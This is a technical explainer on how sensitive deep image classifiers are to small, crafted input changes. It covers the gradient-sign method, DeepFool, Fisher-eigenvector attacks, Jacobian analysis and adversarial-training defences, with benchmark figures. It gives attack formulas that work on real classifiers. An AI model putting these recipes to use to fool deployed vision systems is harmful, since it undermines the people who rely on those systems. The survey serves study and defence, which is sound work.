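# Sensitivity of deep image classifiers to small input changes: how it is measured, why a few features dominate, and what it costs an attacker

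## What it means for an image classifier to be sensitive

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as frog, truck or golden retriever. The best ones are deep neural networks, which pass pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic and learn the coefficients, called weights, from labelled examples. They are much more sensitive to some changes in a picture than to others. Random speckle that makes a picture hard to read often doesn't change the answer, but a change too faint to notice can do so if it is in the right direction. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) describes a network that correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever, but labels it "cabbage butterfly" after a tiny calculated change that leaves the photograph looking the same.

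Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an image altered by no more than a small set amount so that the classifier's answer changes but a person's would not. Sensitivity is a broader subject that covers how fast the network's outputs change as the picture changes, and how much the picture can change before the classifier gives a different answer. Both depend heavily on the direction of the change to the picture.

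### From pixels to a class

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or d = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes, usually enter the network at 224 × 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers normally rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A picture is then one point in a space of d dimensions, and changing the picture moves the point.

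The classifier is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^C$ that turns the d pixel values into C raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit, $F(x)=\arg\max_k f_k(x)$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The loss is a single number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label $y$. The usual choice is $L(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)$, which is near zero when the true class has almost all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss, an attacker tries to raise it by changing only the image.

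The decision boundary is the surface that separates one class's region from another's, and the two largest logits are equal on it. An attack succeeds when it pushes a correctly classified image across this boundary.

### The size of a change

A perturbation δ is the change added to an image x, so the altered image is x + δ. Most papers measure its size with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, is the straight-line distance between the two images. The ℓ∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value.

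The standard ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. On a photograph this looks like faint grain, if it shows at all. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255.

The two norms are not interchangeable. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that researchers commonly set for the same images. On ImageNet, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, because the images have many more values. Neither norm measures what people notice. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the norm a proxy for perceptibility, which is itself subjective. For instance, shifting a detailed photograph one pixel sideways produces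 a large norm but hardly any visible difference.

### Slopes and distances

Four quantities recur in measurements of sensitivity.

- The input gradient, $\nabla_x L=(\partial L/\partial x_1,\dots,\partial L/\partial x_d)$, lists how fast the loss (or one chosen output) changes with each pixel value.
- The Jacobian, $J_{ki}=\partial f_k/\partial x_i$, is the table of rates at which every logit changes with every pixel value, with one row per class.
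- The directional derivative, $Ju$ for a direction u of length 1, gives the rate at which the logits change as the image moves along u.
- The margin along a direction, $m_u(x)=\min\{|t|:F(x+tu)\neq F(x)\}$, is the distance the image must move along u, forwards or backwards, before the predicted class changes.

The first three are slopes at a point, and the Jacobian's largest singular value measures the largest slope over all directions. The margin is a distance, and it can be long even where the slope is steep. Suppose the top logit of one image leads the runner-up by 6, and the lead shrinks by 2 per unit of distance. Another image has a lead of 1 that shrinks by 0.5 per unit. If those slopes hold, the classifier's answer flips after 3 units for the first image and after 2 for the second, even though the first has the steeper slope. But a deep network is nonlinear, so its slopes can change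 well before the image reaches the boundary.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Much of the literature asks which features a classifier is sensitive to, and studies that share the word often measure different things.

A feature can mean a pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use "input feature" in this sense when they note that an 8-bit file discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A feature can also be a pattern in the data, such as a spatial frequency, that corresponds to a direction in image space. Modas relates features of this kind to the distance between images and the decision boundary. Finally, a feature can be a quantity computed inside the network, such as the output of one unit in its last hidden layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, use the word this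 way when they describe earlier work on what individual units respond to. The terms "pixel", "feature direction" and "learned feature" distinguish these three meanings.

The difference between feature directions and learned features affects what a measurement can establish. A feature direction belongs to the space of images, so it is the same for every network, whereas a learned feature exists only in one trained network, and the image change that moves it fastest can differ from image to image. It is also doubtful that learned features are a natural unit of analysis. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for random combinations of units, and found that the images for the random combinations were about as coherent as those for the single unit. They judged coherence by eye, so this evidence is only suggestive.

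### The discoveries of 2013 and 2014

The same 2013 paper brought adversarial examples in deep networks to wide notice. For each image, it chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. It could not solve that problem exactly, so it minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weighting until it found a small change that produced the label. This method succeeded for every image tried on every network studied. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled a varied set of photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps out of 255.

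Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. One of their small networks for reading handwritten digits had a 2% error rate on unaltered test images. Perturbations computed for that network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, raised the error to 100%, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised it only to 2.2%. In another demonstration, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% right.

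Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in pockets of image space that random sampling seldom hits. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation that needs only a linear score $w^\top x$. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation moves every value by ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, and these effects add up to $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For an image with d pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the total is εmd, which grows in proportion to d even though no pixel value moves further.

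With random signs instead, the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. The total effect averages zero and has a typical size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When all the weights have equal magnitude, the aligned perturbation has $\sqrt d$ times the effect of a typical random one, a factor of about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Both perturbations have the same size in either norm.

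A deep network is not linear, but the argument suggests treating it as if it were over a short distance. That gives the fast gradient sign method, a single step of

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. This limit is generous, about eight times 8/255, but they justified it by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible. On ImageNet, a harder test, the one-step method produced error rates of about 63–69% for limits from 2/255 to 32/255, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). So one step is often enough, but not always, and a larger step in the same direction is not reliably better.

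The recipe's success does not prove the explanation behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly, using the fact that many networks consist of linear pieces joined together. It found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different pieces, and that the network is markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This rules out the literal version of the 2014 account, but a looser version could still hold, because the network's output can change fairly steadily along a path that crosses many pieces.

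### What the attacker can see

The gradient-sign step needs derivatives, which an attacker with white-box access can compute directly from the network's weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images, each counted as a query, and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or only a label. Higham notes that a black-box attacker can still estimate derivatives by finite differences, changing the input slightly and recording how the output changes, but the number of queries needed grows with the number of directions probed.

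### Robustness in 2026

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the deep network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 91%, which also suggests that random noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

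Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The usual reference is the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues present in *RobustBench*. It relies on AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, three of which use gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that a defence is therefore unlikely to score well merely by obscuring its gradients, because the fourth attack doesn't need them.

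The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench. The ImageNet figures for MeanSparse come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and those for plain Swin-L appear in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
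| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, on 1,000 images | 79.7% | 62.3% |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack still pushed nearly all networks without robust training below 10% accuracy. The best defended networks still lose about a fifth of their accuracy to changes most people would not notice, and they are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than ordinary networks of the same architecture. He also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which may reflect a lack of submissions as much as a lack of progress.

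These robust accuracies are all upper bounds, because a better attack can only lower them. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but an attack tailored to its design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The ImageNet figures come from AutoAttack alone, so the MeanSparse model's true robust accuracy there could well be a few points lower.

They also hold only for the kind of change tested. Croce and colleagues ran four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy simulated fog, a large change not optimised by an attacker. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the pictures correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across a wider range of corruptions.

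A robust network does not necessarily classify images as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time. The average had to be one half, because each choice matched exactly one network in the pair, but the experiment also showed that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other robust models give a fairer comparison because they were not used to generate the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

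## Derivative measurements at a single image

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its slopes at an image exactly, without testing altered copies. Using those slopes to predict when the class will change requires assuming that they stay the same all the way to the decision boundary, so the predictions become less reliable as the perturbation grows.

### Slopes without the full Jacobian

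Consider a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to every resulting number. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write the Jacobian of such a network as a product of matrices. For the logits, the product is

$$J=W_LD_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1$$

Here $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer ℓ, and $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at that layer. The common ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slopes are 1 for active units and 0 for the rest. Different images activate different units, so J differs from image to image even though the weights are fixed.

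Multiplying all these matrices together would be slow, and most measurements need only J times a vector. Multiplying from the left by a vector u of C numbers gives $u^\top J$, the vector-Jacobian product, and each step multiplies only a vector by a matrix. A backward pass computes this product from the last layer to the first. If $u=e_k$, the vector with 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere, the result is the gradient of logit k. If $u=p-e_y$, where p is the vector of probabilities and y the true class, the result is the gradient of the loss. One backward pass gives the slopes for all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture.

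Multiplying the Jacobian $J$ on the right by a direction $v$ in image space gives the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$, which is the directional derivative along $v$. Some software offers only backward passes, but *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) notes that two of them are enough to compute $Jv$. The first gives $J^\top u$, which is a linear function of $u$, and a second backward pass through that function gives $Jv$.

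Computing all of J takes one backward pass per class. CIFAR-10 needs ten passes, but ImageNet needs a thousand, and its matrix has 150 million entries and fills about 600 megabytes. Networks that output a whole image need even more memory. In *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020), the Jacobians of a convolutional network for ten samples took up 16 gigabytes.

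Power iteration finds the direction that J stretches most without writing J down. It starts from a random v and alternates the two products, rescaling each result to length 1:

$$u\leftarrow \frac{Jv}{\|Jv\|_2},\qquad v\leftarrow \frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|_2}$$

The vector v converges to the right singular vector with the largest singular value, σ₁, and $\|Jv\|_2$ converges to σ₁. Each round shrinks the other components of v, relative to this one, by a factor of at least (σ₁/σ₂)², so a few rounds are enough unless the two largest singular values are close. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) uses this procedure to find the largest singular value of the linear piece that contains a given image.

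### The smallest change that flips the class

Let c be the predicted class and j a rival. Write $m=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$ for the gap between their logits, and w for row j of J minus row c. If the network were linear, a perturbation δ would close the gap by $w\cdot\delta$, and the two classes would tie once $w\cdot\delta=m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\delta$ is never more than $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, so no perturbation shorter than $m/\|w\|_2$ can produce the tie. One that points along w does it at exactly that length:

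$$\delta^*=\frac{m\,w}{\|w\|_2^2}$$

A slightly longer step flips the class. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own m and w, and the nearest rival is the one with the smallest $m/\|w\|_2$, which need not be the class with the second-highest score. By the same reasoning, the margin for a single rival along any unit direction u is $m/|w\cdot u|$.

Balda and colleagues extend the result to other norms. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the smallest change to each pixel value that suffices against the linearised network is $m/\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of w. Each pixel value moves in the direction given by the sign of its entry in w, as in the gradient-sign step, but with the logit gap in place of the loss. They suggest averaging this ratio over a test set as a measure of robustness.

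Real networks are nonlinear, so the formula usually misses the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) therefore computes the step, moves the image and recomputes the slopes at the new point, repeating until the class changes, with a slight overshoot at the end. The total perturbation is short, but not necessarily the shortest. A minimal perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) measured the angle and found that DeepFool's perturbations often don't. DeepFool distances reported as margins are therefore upper bounds on the true margin.

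### No more directions than classes

J has C rows, so its rank is at most C. Changes to an image therefore have no first-order effect on any logit within a subspace of at least 3,062 of the 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10, and at least 149,528 of 150,528 for ImageNet. Every δ* is a difference of rows of J, so it lies in the remaining subspace, which has at most C dimensions. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that makes the same point about targeted attacks, which can be written as combinations of J's right singular vectors.

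The bound follows from the shape of the matrix, so it holds even for an untrained network with random weights. A ten-class network is therefore expected to have only ten sensitive directions at an image, but finding that one of them outweighs the other nine can be informative.

The bound applies to each image separately. The rows of J change from image to image, so 308 CIFAR-10 images with ten independent rows each could together cover all 3,072 dimensions. Testing whether real images share their sensitive directions requires measurements pooled over many images.

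*Neural Expansion* (2026) examined the Jacobian of a network's internal representation, whose rank isn't directly limited by the number of classes. In a CIFAR-10 network, typically 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero, and over 99.5% of the spectrum was effectively zero. This is some evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions even without that limit. But the 99.5% seems to be a share of all 3,072 input dimensions, and if the representation has fewer units than that, some of the singular values must be zero.

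### A worked example

Take a classifier with two classes and three input features. At some image its Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0.4&0\\-3&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the first class leads by m = 1.2. Subtracting the first row from the second gives w = (−6, −0.4, 0).

| Direction | Rate at which the gap closes | Distance to the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Feature one, downwards | 6 | 0.2 |
| Feature two, downwards | 0.4 | 3.0 |
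| Feature three | 0 | never |
| Along w | 6.013 | 0.1996 |

The shortest perturbation is δ* = (−0.199, −0.013, 0), almost the same as moving feature one alone. Under an ℓ∞ limit, lowering features one and two by 1.2/6.4 = 0.1875 each is enough.

The singular values of J are about 4.25 and 0.28. Their squares are 18.08 and 0.08, and the effective dimension, a count of the directions that carry most of the spectrum, is

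$$\frac{(18.08+0.08)^2}{18.08^2+0.08^2}\approx1.01$$

The rank bound allows two directions here, but one accounts for nearly all of the sensitivity. Power iteration finds that direction quickly. When it starts from equal parts of the three features, the ratio of feature two to feature one in v is 0.0708 after one round and 0.06698 after two. The exact value is 0.06696.

In this example the top singular vector and w point in almost the same direction, but they need not. If both rows of J were (5, 0, 0), the top singular value would be larger, at 7.07, but increasing feature one would raise both logits equally and leave the class unchanged.

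### Change in the probabilities

Softmax probabilities don't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so one way to avoid counting such shared rises is to measure the change in the probabilities instead of the logits. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/p_k')$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and p′ agree and positive otherwise.

For a small perturbation, the first-order term of this divergence is $-\delta\cdot\sum_k p_k\nabla\log p_k$. It vanishes because the sum equals $\sum_k\nabla p_k$ and the probabilities always add up to one. What remains is $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$, where G is the Fisher information matrix:

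$$G=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla\log p_k)(\nabla\log p_k)^\top$$

Differentiating $\log p_k=f_k-\log\sum_je^{f_j}$ gives $\nabla\log p_k=J^\top(e_k-p)$. Substituting this and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$G=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J$$

The middle matrix turns any vector of equal numbers into zero, so changes common to all the logits don't contribute to G, and G has rank at most C − 1. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, give the slightly looser bound of C.

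A small perturbation of a given length changes the probabilities most when it lies along G's top eigenvector. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used this direction in their one-step spectral attack. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the attack uses the sign that raises the loss. G would have about 23 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour picture, so the attack avoids forming it and instead runs power iteration on the gradients for the separate classes. On ImageNet this took 48 seconds with all the classes and about 3 seconds with a random sample of them.

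The attack improved only slightly on a single step along the plain loss gradient. The average ℓ2 perturbation length needed to fool the network fell from 2.11 to 1.80 on handwritten digits, from 1.11 to 1.06 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.48 to 0.47 on ImageNet.

The two-class example suggests why. Its probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23, and $G = p_1p_2\,ww^\top$, so the top eigenvector is $w$, the direction of the shortest perturbation. The loss gradient, $p_2w$, points the same way, so the spectral attack and the plain gradient step are the same when there are two classes. With more classes, they differ only to the extent that several classes besides the predicted one have substantial probability, and the spectral attack requires a gradient for each class used.

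G's top eigenvalue also depends on how confident the network is. In the example it is $p_1p_2\|w\|_2^2\approx6.4$. Raising the logit gap from 1.2 to 10 while keeping the slopes fixed moves the boundary about eight times as far away, but divides the eigenvalue by nearly 4,000. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) gives a general upper bound on the eigenvalue of $2\max_kp_k(1-p_k)\,\sigma_1^2$. The eigenvalue is usually below this bound because the direction in which the probabilities are most sensitive to the logits is rarely the one J stretches most.

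This dependence may explain why Zhao and colleagues found, in 800 randomly chosen digit and CIFAR-10 images, that the size of the smallest successful perturbation fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the eigenvalue. For a confident two-class prediction, that logarithm is about $2\log\|w\|_2-m$, and the distance to the decision boundary is $m/\|w\|_2$. If the slope $\|w\|_2$ is similar across images, the relationship is linear and the eigenvalue is mostly an indirect measure of the logit gap $m$.

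Zhao and colleagues also trained a detector of adversarial examples on the 20 largest eigenvalues of G. Both datasets they used have ten classes, so at least 11 of those eigenvalues were zero for every image.

Shu and Zhu point out that rescaling the inputs also changes the size of the Jacobian. Storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every slope by 255 and G's eigenvalues by 255². They propose measuring a gradient relative to G, so that rescaling doesn't affect the result.

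### The Fisher direction in training

If a large top eigenvalue makes a network vulnerable, training might suppress it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, tried this with a simplified penalty that replaces G with the small C × C Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, whose trace is $\sum_k1/p_k$. They report fewer successful attacks, but the penalty contains no derivative with respect to the image, so it doesn't measure the eigenvalue it is meant to control. Its only direct effect is to discourage confident predictions. In the two-class formula, lower confidence with unchanged slopes makes the eigenvalue larger, so any real protection must come from a side effect, perhaps smaller slopes.

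In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the eigenvector itself to alter training images. They build a matrix A whose C columns are the gradients $\nabla\log p_k$, each multiplied by $\sqrt{p_k}$, so that $G=AA^\top$. The C × C matrix $A^\top A$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G, and multiplying its top eigenvector by A gives the top eigenvector of G. For CIFAR-10, A has 30,720 entries, while G has 9.4 million. During training, they shift each value in an image by 8/255, up or down according to the sign of the matching eigenvector entry, and train the network on both the original and the altered copy. The published algorithm leaves out Zhao and colleagues' check on the eigenvector's sign, so some of these shifts may lower the loss.

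The comparison below uses ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps within the size limit. TRADES is a training method that penalises the KL divergence between predictions on original and altered images. The hybrid method, Wei and colleagues' own alternative, is a multi-step gradient attack that increases the sum of the ordinary loss and the KL divergence and doesn't use eigenvectors.

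| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | Median top eigenvalue of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| Hybrid loss | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| Fisher eigenvector | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

The Fisher method has the highest robust accuracy, but the hybrid loss comes within a third of a percentage point of it without a Fisher matrix. The eigenvalue doesn't track robustness closely. TRADES has twice the median eigenvalue of PGD training but is more robust, and the Fisher method has a quarter of the hybrid loss's eigenvalue but almost the same robust accuracy. Greater confidence could explain some of that last difference in eigenvalue. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit, so they aren't comparable with leaderboard scores at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

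The Fisher method lost its advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The hybrid loss was more robust there on all three ResNet sizes tested. Wei and colleagues suggest that the top eigenvector is harder to estimate with so many classes. All the methods they tested also did worse on a vision transformer, an architecture that compares distant patches of the picture directly. The transformer's gradients varied more from batch to batch than those of the other networks.

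### Effective rank in 26 vision encoders

The largest recent survey of Jacobian spectra, Chung and Kim's *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026), seems at first to contradict the claim that one direction dominates. It measured 26 pretrained vision encoders, which turn a picture into an embedding (a list of numbers for other programs to use). These embeddings have between 384 and 2,048 numbers, so the rank bound does not force the effective rank to be low. Averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, the effective rank of the Jacobian ranged from 14.1 for ConvNeXt-Large, trained to classify, to 29.9 for SwAV, trained by clustering unlabelled pictures.

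These effective ranks can't exceed 32, because Chung and Kim computed each one from 32 singular values, obtained by probing the Jacobian along 32 random, mutually perpendicular directions. Untrained copies of the same networks averaged 30.9, close to the maximum. When a measured value is near 30, the Jacobian's true effective rank could therefore be about 30 or far higher.

Their formula, $(\sum\sigma)^2/\sum\sigma^2$, also uses the singular values themselves, where the worked example used their squares. If one singular value is 10 and the other 31 are 1, Chung and Kim's formula gives an effective rank of 12.8, while the version with squares gives 1.7. The squares are the natural choice for sensitivity because they determine how much each direction contributes to the squared change in the output. So a score of 14 from Chung and Kim's formula doesn't rule out a single direction with a much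 larger effect than any other.

The comparison with untrained networks is more reliable, because the ceiling and the formula are the same for both. On images of pure noise, training lowered the effective rank of all 26 encoders, by 12.5 on average. ConvNeXt-Base dropped the most, from 31.9 to 7.0. On photographs, the four encoders trained to classify scored between 14.1 and 18.7, towards the low end. Chung and Kim argue that a classification loss constrains J only along directions that separate the classes. They were studying whether encoders keep track of which shape is where, and effective rank predicted this fairly well (a correlation of 0.69). They ran no adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether a low effective rank makes an encoder easier or harder to fool.

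### Sensitive directions without input derivatives

The methods so far all differentiate the network with respect to the image. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, look for sensitive directions without doing so. Their starting point is that the ReLU of a vector z is $\tfrac12(z+|z|)$, where |z| is z with every entry made positive. Since |z| has the same length as z, a mirror reflection, known as a Householder reflection, takes one to the other: $|z|=(I-2vv^\top)z$, with v a vector of length 1 along $z-|z|$. It follows that

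$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^\top)z$$

For this particular z, the activation removes only the part of z that lies along v. If z = (3, −1, −2), then v points along (0, −1, −2), and removing that part leaves (3, 0, 0), which is the activation's output.

Leaving out the constants, a network with L layers of weights then becomes

$$f(x)=W_L(I-v_{L-1}v_{L-1}^\top)W_{L-1}\cdots(I-v_1v_1^\top)W_1x$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^{L-1}$ terms. The one without any v is the same for every image. All the others have rank one, and they add up to a matrix of rank at most L − 1, which responds only to input directions in the span of

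$$\psi_\ell=W_1^\top W_2^\top\cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell,\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L-1$$

Computing $\psi_\ell$ requires the transposed weights of the layers up to ℓ and the change that the activation made at layer ℓ. This calculation resembles a backward pass without the activation slopes.

The formula is exact at z but not at nearby points. Adding (0, 0.2, −0.1) to the z above leaves the true ReLU output at (3, 0, 0), while the formula with v held fixed gives (3, 0.2, −0.1). The expansion is therefore not the Jacobian, and finding out whether its directions are the sensitive ones requires an experiment.

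Johnson and Rim ran that experiment on a small convolutional network for MNIST, the standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. After they rewrote its pooling layers as ReLU layers, the network had seven activations and so seven directions per image. AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 10% of the image's ℓ2 length, succeeded on 28.01% of test images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions instead lowered it only to 25.42%.

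So most of the attack's effect depends on a subspace with under 1% of the dimensions. The random control shows that a few attacks fail after almost any small alteration, probably because they had barely crossed the boundary. Johnson and Rim compared the expansion only with random directions. A tougher control would have removed the loss gradient or the top singular vectors of J, to test whether the expansion finds anything that an ordinary derivative doesn't.

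The seven directions also work poorly as attacks. Moving images along them one at a time, by up to three times the AutoAttack limit, fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. The expansion does not use the label, so it shows where the output might change a lot but not which combination of directions leads to another class.

For training, Johnson and Rim carry the same activation differences forward to the logits and penalise the network if adding them would change its prediction. An epoch, one pass through the training images, takes 12.7 seconds with this method. An epoch of PGD training takes about 5.4 seconds plus 2.65 for each gradient step, so the new method takes as long as PGD with 2.8 steps, and PGD with the usual 40 steps takes 8.7 times as long. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the perturbation limit expressed as a share of the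 image's length.

| Limit | No defence | Householder training | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim stress that their method matches 40-step training up to a limit of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.02, but even the undefended network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy in that range. The comparison is more informative at larger limits, where the method gives real protection for the computation it needs, but PGD training gives clearly more. Johnson and Rim attribute the shortfall to their expansion, which describes the network only close to the original image. They tested nothing larger than MNIST and do not claim that the results carry over.

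### Curvature, larger steps and masked gradients

A direction with zero slope can still lead to another class. In the worked example, the linear estimate from J is that feature three never flips the class. But suppose the gap along it is $1.2-1.2t^2$ after a move of t. The slope at the image is still zero, but the class flips at t = 1, a third of the distance that feature two needs. Balda and colleagues note that perturbations in the null space of J, the directions it sends to zero, require a higher-order analysis. By the rank bound, the null space includes nearly all the dimensions of image space.

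The slopes at an image can be unreliable for predicting the effect of larger steps, even in ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. The slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off, and an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie on different linear pieces. How far the slopes remain a good guide has to be measured for each network, and *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) studies this for image encoders.

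Gradients can also be misleadingly small at the image itself. Multiplying both logits in the worked example by 100 changes neither the predictions nor the distance to the flip, because m and w grow by the same factor. The Jacobian's top singular value rises from 4.25 to 425, which makes the network look 100 times more sensitive. But the loss gradient, $p_2w$, is computed as zero, because $p_2$ is now about 10⁻⁵², too small for a 32-bit number to hold. Judged by that gradient, the network looks completely insensitive.

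Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated. A defence that rounds pixel values before classifying masks the gradient, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Masking can also arise inside a network. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* cites work in which near-zero singular values blocked the gradient, and restoring it made attacks stronger.

A common check for masked gradients is to attack the network with perturbations computed on a different one. If these reduce accuracy more than perturbations computed on the network itself, the tested network's gradients are probably masked. Johnson and Rim's defended network passed this check. With perturbations limited to 0.075, its accuracy was 94.94% under direct attack, 97.28% against examples made for a second network trained the same way, and 98.47% against examples made for the undefended network.

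## Measurements along chosen features

The steepest direction at an image usually looks like noise, so a gradient rarely shows whether a classifier depends on fine texture, overall brightness or a handful of pixels. To test for such dependence, researchers choose the features first, then move images along each one and record how the logits or the predicted class change. The test needs a control, because moving an image in an arbitrary direction also produces some change.

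### The random-subspace baseline

Let p be the loss gradient at an image with d pixel values, and let u be a random unit vector. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove that $(u\cdot p)^2$ equals $\|p\|_2^2/d$ on average. For k perpendicular random directions, these squares add up to $(k/d)\|p\|_2^2$ on average, so the gradient's projection onto their subspace is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times as long as the gradient itself.

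Seven random directions among 784 pixels therefore capture about 9.4% of the gradient's length. Johnson and Rim's control removed that many random directions from attacks on handwritten digits of that size. Ten random directions capture 5.7% for CIFAR-10, and one captures 0.26% for ImageNet.

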